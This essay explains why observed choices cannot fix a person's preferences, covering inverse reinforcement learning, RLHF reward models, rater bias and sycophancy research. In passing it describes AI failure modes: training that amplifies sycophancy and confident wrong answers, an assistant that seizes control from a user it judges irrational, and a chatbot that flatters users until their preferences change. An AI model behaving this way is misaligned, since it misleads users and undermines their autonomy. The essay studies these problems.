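Suppose the canteen director can no longer ask her customers to reflect or explain themselves, but has a perfect record of what each customer takes under every arrangement of the food. Researchers in artificial intelligence face a similar problem. They want to build systems that act on what people want, which is hard to write down as a rule. In inverse reinforcement learning, a computer instead observes what a person does and infers her reward function, which scores how good each action is for her in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that observation alone cannot identify this function if the person may be making mistakes.

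### Many explanations for one customer

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is her reward function, and p is her planner, which contains all her skill and biases. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, π, which is a rule for what to do in every situation. A pair fits her behaviour if p(R) = π. The computer is given π and has to work out p and R, which is a little like being told that two numbers add up to 12 and having to find the first.

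A customer like Joe picks the cake or the fruit, whichever is in front. Each row of the table is a pair that predicts exactly this behaviour.

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Picks the dish with the highest reward | 1 for the dish in front, 0 for the other |
| Picks the dish with the lowest reward | −1 for the dish in front, 0 for the other |
| Takes the dish in front, whatever the rewards | 0 for both dishes |
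| Takes the dish in front, whatever the rewards | 1 for fruit, 0 for cake |
| Takes the dish in front, whatever the rewards | 1 for cake, 0 for fruit |

In the top row, Joe is perfectly rational and cares only about position. In the second row, he is perfectly irrational and always takes the dish he likes less. In the middle row, he wants nothing. In the last two rows, he has a settled taste but lets the display distract him from it, and the taste differs between the two rows. A director who wants to help Joe should put the fruit in front if he wants fruit and the cake in front if he wants cake. If he always takes the dish he likes less, she should hand him the one he doesn't reach for.

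The same trick works for any reward function R. One can define a planner that ignores R and produces π, so the pair fits Joe's choices. Observing more of his choices doesn't help, because π already specifies what he would do in every situation.

Some ambiguity about a person's rewards remains even if the computer knows how she plans. Her behaviour would stay the same if all her rewards were doubled, or if she received a bonus for entering a situation and lost it on leaving. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes roughly the second ambiguity when it concludes that behaviour fixes rewards only up to a "state-dependent potential". Both changes are fairly harmless because they leave the best course of action the same. The ambiguity about Joe is much worse. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an assistant does, some reward function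 that fits the person's behaviour makes the assistant's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several theories that fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann find that this preference does not exclude the theory that Joe is brilliant at getting what he doesn't want, though that theory seems needlessly complicated. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

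One short instruction, to apply the planner to the reward function, turns a program for the simplest pair that fits Joe's behaviour into a program for his policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the pairs in the top three rows of the table. The planner that ignores rewards simply follows the policy. The perfect maximiser gets a reward of 1 for whatever the policy would choose and 0 for everything else, and picks the highest. The perfect minimiser gets a reward of -1 for whatever the policy would choose and 0 for everything else, and picks the lowest. All three pairs are therefore nearly as simple as the simplest pair that fits.

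Reversing signs also produces an alternative to the correct pair (p, R), whatever that pair is. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then −p applied to −R produces the same behaviour as p applied to R, and its program is only two minus signs longer. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

The length of a program depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the right pair takes a single character, but only by already knowing the right pair. Accounting for a program's running time doesn't solve the problem either.

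Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the right pair is more complicated than the absurd ones, in which case a preference for simplicity would favour the absurd ones. They argue for this without proving it. A full account of someone's errors would have to include, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate and why it has less effect on what she will pay for wine. Their claim seems plausible, but the argument about minus signs doesn't depend on it.

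### An assumption from outside the data

To infer what someone wants, an observer must assume something about which rewards are likely or what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and compare the need for them to Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must already share such assumptions.

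Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can help separate values from errors. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob, who is betting confidently. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers. She calls, so the players show their cards and the better hand wins the money. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he has the one hand that beats hers. The two explanations give her opposite rewards. An observer could tell which is true by seeing whether she reasoned from the cards or from Bob's manner, but would first have to know which processes in her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob.

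Asking Alice what she wants is easier, but it also requires an assumption. Her answer is also behavior, and a planner that always produces lies would fit it as well as one that produces the truth. We normally assume that people are sincere and know roughly what they want. That is sensible for Alice's aims in a card game, but the assumption is weaker for a customer whose answer depends on whether he is at the counter or at his desk.

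The theorem gives critics of purification only limited support, because it applies equally to people whose choices are perfectly consistent. A woman who takes fruit every day may love it, or she may hate it and always choose what she hates, but nobody would conclude that she has no preference. Köszegi and Rabin made a similar point about cake and death. The theorem is about whether an observer can discover a person's preferences, which could exist without being discoverable. It also assumes that everyone has a reward function that ranks all of their options, which favors purifiers and which Infante and colleagues deny. SuperReasoner, who couldn't rank the cake and the fruit, has no such function.

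But purifiers have to defend a premise about what counts as an error, because they can't identify errors from data about choices alone, however much they collect. Infante and colleagues had already raised this objection to the model of the wine buyer, and the theorem extends it to every model of behaviour.

### How chatbots learn from comparisons

Developers of chatbots rely on such a premise when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paid raters read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developers fit a reward model, a learned function that scores answers, to these choices. They then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly, without letting it drift too far from how it answered before.

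To get from choices to scores, developers usually use the Bradley-Terry model. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers, the chance that a rater prefers a to b is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

Raters split evenly between answers with equal scores. They prefer an answer that scores 1 point higher 73% of the time, and one that scores 3 points higher 95% of the time.

Suppose that 60% of raters prefer a wrong answer to a hedged correct one because the wrong answer's confident tone misleads them. Setting the formula equal to 0.6 gives a difference in scores of ln(0.6/0.4), so the reward model scores the wrong answer 0.405 higher. Interpreting these scores as measures of value means treating the minority's correct choices as random slips from a shared ranking that favours the wrong answer. Adding more raters would make the estimate of 0.405 more precise but would not correct this mistake.

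The formula is a special case of Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing an option with value U is proportional to exp(βU), where β measures how reliably the person picks better options. She chooses at random if β is 0 and almost perfectly if it is very large. If β and U both change sign, βU stays the same and so do all the probabilities. Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse person, who tends to pick what she likes less, therefore fits the raters' choices exactly as well. Developers exclude her by assuming that β is positive, which hardly anyone would dispute. The assumption that raters' errors are random is much easier to dispute.

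On this interpretation, the method is a form of preference purification with a very simple theory of error, in which every answer has a true score and raters depart from it only by chance. A developer could avoid this claim by treating the scores as a convenient summary of the raters' choices, which would be close to what Infante and colleagues call regularisation. She would then need some other reason to train a chatbot to give higher-scoring answers.

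Training can also turn a modest bias among raters into a large one in the chatbot. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the standard result that ideal training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(s·r), where r is the answer's score and s is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a chatbot starts out equally likely to give the confident wrong answer and the hedged correct one, and their scores differ by 0.405.

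| Strength of training, s | Chance of the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 98% |

Strong training would thus make the chatbot give the wrong answer nearly every time, although 40% of raters rejected it. Shapira and his co-authors mainly study sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with what a user already believes. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreement above correction, and training on those scores changed the chatbots' behaviour in every set-up. The effect is smaller when a chatbot is already very likely to give the right answer. If it started with a 1% chance of giving the wrong one, training at strength 1 would raise that only to 1.5%.

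### Early attempts to model mistakes

Some researchers tried to give the computer a better theory of error before RLHF became common. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a model of people who may have false beliefs or be impatient, or both. An impatient person in the model divides the value of anything d steps in the future by 1 + kd, where k measures her impatience. She may set out for a vegetarian café, pass a donut shop on the way and go in. If she can predict this, she may take a longer route that avoids the shop.

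In one test, someone eats at the donut shop twice and at the café once. A model that allows only for random errors infers that she prefers donuts. Evans and his co-authors' model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because on that visit she took the long way round, as someone would if she knew she might be tempted. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% also thought she preferred the café, but the margin of error was seven points, so this could easily be an even split.

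The model assumes that a person prefers what she would choose without impatience, so it treats giving in to the donuts as an error. Thaler and Sunstein would agree. Sugden would say that she may simply have changed her mind outside the shop, and Bernheim would leave the two restaurants unranked, since she knew what both served. The model's inferences are easier to defend when the error is a false belief. If someone walks to a noodle shop that turns out to be closed and then settles for the café, nearly everyone would infer that she wanted noodles. Köszegi and Rabin use similar reasoning when they infer a gambler's mistaken beliefs from her bets.

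An observer who assumes the wrong bias can do more harm than one who assumes none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. She underestimated the work, but an observer who attributes every mistake to impatience might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night. An assistant that believed this might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

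Shah and colleagues therefore had a neural network learn how people plan instead of telling it which biases to expect. They tested it on simulated people whose real rewards they knew, moving around a grid. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they still had to make an assumption. In one version, the network started as a nearly perfect planner and then adjusted to observed behaviour, which amounts to assuming that people are close to rational. In another, it first practised on tasks where the researchers gave it the rewards.

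They scored each method by how much real reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the rewards the method inferred. The network scored about 86% of the maximum when it started as a good planner, and about 90% when it was first trained with known rewards. With neither advantage, it scored 2.6%, yet this version was the best at predicting behaviour. For simulated people who planned perfectly, it predicted 72% of moves on new grids, compared with 64% for the network that started as a good planner. A network can therefore predict choices well while inferring almost nothing about what the chooser wants. The researchers could detect this only because they had set the rewards themselves, which nobody can do for real people.

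Both their assumptions have counterparts in economics. Assuming that people are nearly rational is a mild form of the belief in an inner rational agent. Telling the computer the rewards for some tasks is closer to Bernheim's method of observing choices among options he has made clear, except that the researcher, rather than the chooser, supplies the preference.

### Raters who disagree

Raters may also choose differently because they are in different situations. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not available to the reward model, such as the rater's income, mood or interpretation of the instructions. The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell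 Grant, an American grant for students with low incomes.

Suppose that the information harms each of the 80% who are well off slightly, by 1 unit of value, and benefits each of the other 20% by 10 units. The average benefit is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant if its developers want to maximise average benefit. But only 20% of raters prefer answers that mention it, so the reward model scores those answers 1.39 lower. Comparisons record which answer each rater preferred but not how much it mattered to her. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when there are many answers, the usual method ranks each one by its average win rate against the others, as in a voting rule called the Borda count. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

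They count irrationality as another kind of hidden context. If raters' errors average out to zero and follow the same pattern for every answer, the usual method still ranks the answers correctly. But a shared liking for a confident tone raises the average rating of confident answers, so even a method that recovered the average perfectly would treat that liking as part of the raters' values.

Their alternative is a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. They trained it on data in which some raters had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless, but the data didn't show which raters had judged which. They tested it on prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of these prompts. When one version of the new model used the bottom of each answer's range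 as its score, that figure was 13%, and the model's accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

This method does not require deciding which context reveals a person's true preference. If the hidden context were which dish is in front, the model would give both of Joe's dishes a wide range of scores and leave open which one he really wants. Bernheim and Rangel's ranking has gaps for a similar reason. The developers still have to decide what to do about a wide range. Judging answers by their worst score is a value judgement about risk, though it is easy to defend when the worst outcome is a dangerous answer.

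### Standards in place of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to building AI systems to satisfy people's preferences. But they suggest a way to infer preferences from imperfect behaviour, by assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and brainpower. An observer who assumes this will expect people to take shortcuts and make plans that fail, but not to pursue the opposite of what they want. The observer will also give more weight to choices made after longer thought.

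Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. If it does, it is by supplying a normative assumption, which Armstrong and Mindermann said was necessary. It is also a form of purification, because it associates people's preferences with what they would do if more thoughtful and informed. Armstrong and Mindermann had been sceptical of similar ideas. They thought explaining biases as sensible shortcuts would be extremely difficult in practice and would wrongly assume that people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

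Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' larger objection is that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, often while they are deciding. They propose a three-stage model in which Joe would judge the dishes separately for health and pleasure, try to weigh these judgements against each other, and then choose, even if the weighing had left the dishes unranked. This is close to Thoma's view that Joe's desires may not settle which dish he should prefer.

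They conclude that an AI system should meet standards appropriate to its role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate these standards. Coherent extrapolated volition would instead keep an idealised form of people's wishes as the target. The proposal for negotiated standards resembles Sugden's contractarian approach in that both are based on what people could agree to, but Sugden wants to give people more to choose from rather than to set standards for what they get.

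A standard of honesty would rule out the confident wrong answer even if 60% of raters liked it. But raters have to apply the standard, and a confident tone may mislead a rater into judging the wrong answer honest. Her mistake is then about a fact, so a fact-checker can correct it without a theory of what she truly prefers. Standards help less when a person's own aims conflict. A good assistant could tell Joe about the sugar in the cake and how much he enjoyed it last time, but honesty wouldn't determine which dish to recommend.

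### Measuring raters' errors

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how unstable raters' judgements are by finding cases where the same person had rated nearly the same thing twice on a 100-point scale. In one dataset, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases, or 20%. One rater scored a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" on three occasions, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

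In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful requests were, the figure was 36%. This overstates the problem, because four of the seven pairs of requests differed in ways that could justify different ratings. For the three pairs that meant the same thing, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

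Some of these raters probably had no opinion, so there was no purified preference for a reward model to recover. A settled view of a greeting could hardly have produced those three ratings. Others may have noticed different things each time. One rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Ghafouri and colleagues count this as a preference that the rater constructed on the spot, and the critics of purification describe Joe the same way.

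The inconsistencies weren't random either. The more consistent half of raters in the second dataset judged requests to be 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. But consistent raters aren't necessarily right, since someone who calls everything harmful is perfectly consistent. Filtering raters this way treats coherence as the test of a genuine preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it would produce better reward models.

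Asking raters to explain their choices is an unreliable way to find mistakes, because an explanation is weak evidence that the rater had a good reason. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of chatbot answers and give their reasons. In 200 cases, the page where they gave their reasons presented the rejected answer as their choice. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and some praised features that only the rejected answer had. Poor memory may explain part of this, since they couldn't see the two answers side by side again.

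Wu also trained reward models on data with some choices reversed at random. Reversing 16% of choices halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers in a small model, while a larger model's gap halved at 33%. But with 10% of choices reversed, accuracy in predicting raters' choices fell by less than one percentage point. Developers who check only this accuracy could easily miss the damage, much as good predictions concealed useless rewards in Shah and colleagues' experiment.

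The example of the confident wrong answer is realistic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook from 2026, lists a preference for fluent wrong answers among the common sources of error in this kind of data. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five high-quality reward models, including the best available, and found that they still had problems with overconfidence, sycophancy and answer length. Individual biases can be small, though they still matter if strong training amplifies them. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that length, sentiment and politeness each had limited influence on which answers people preferred.

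Raters who work under the same conditions may also share temporary biases. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress could shift many raters' judgements in the same direction. Suppose 60% of rested raters prefer the hedged correct answer but only 30% of exhausted ones do. If half of the choices come from each group, the correct answer wins 45% of comparisons and scores 0.2 lower than the wrong one. Hiring more raters would not help if they were equally tired. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose ways to test for this effect but have not measured it.

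### Recent corrections and what they assume

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes giving less weight to choices that raters probably made irrationally. The method estimates how rational a rater is likely to be when judging a particular prompt and its answers. This is traditional purification, since it assumes that some choices are closer than others to what the rater really intends.

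Its success depends on distinguishing the misled raters' choices from the others. If a developer halves the weight of all 100 choices between the confident and the hedged answer, the ratio stays at 60 to 40, and for that pair taken alone the wrong answer still scores 0.405 higher. If she halves only the weight of the 60 who were misled, the ratio becomes 30 to 40, and the correct answer scores 0.288 higher. But she then has to know who was misled, which in this case means knowing which answer is correct.

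Shapira and colleagues rely on outside knowledge more openly. They define a sycophantic failure as agreeing with a false belief, and they subtract a penalty from the scores of agreeable answers, just large enough to stop training from making such failures more common. Like Bernheim, they correct factual misunderstandings without needing to know what raters would ideally want. The penalty has no obvious use for questions that involve no false belief, such as how blunt a chatbot should be with a grieving person.

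Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study people who get better at pursuing their goals over time. They prove that a computer can infer such a person's rewards in some settings but not in others. Their assumption that people improve in this way resembles Plott's discovered-preference hypothesis and faces the same objection, that experience may give a person a new goal rather than more skill at pursuing the old one.

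This worry becomes practical when AI systems influence the people they serve. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI systems, so a system could satisfy people by changing what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann had noticed a related danger, that an assistant which concludes a person is bad at pursuing her own rewards can often serve those rewards better by taking control away from her. They can describe manipulation as putting a person in a situation where she does badly by her own reward function, but they must first make an assumption about her errors to determine what that function is.

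Suppose a chatbot flatters its users until they prefer flattery to correction. Their later ratings would be consistent and favourable, but nobody could tell from these ratings alone whether the chatbot was serving them well, as their later preference implies, or had taught them to make a mistake, as their earlier preference implies, because both interpretations predict the same ratings.
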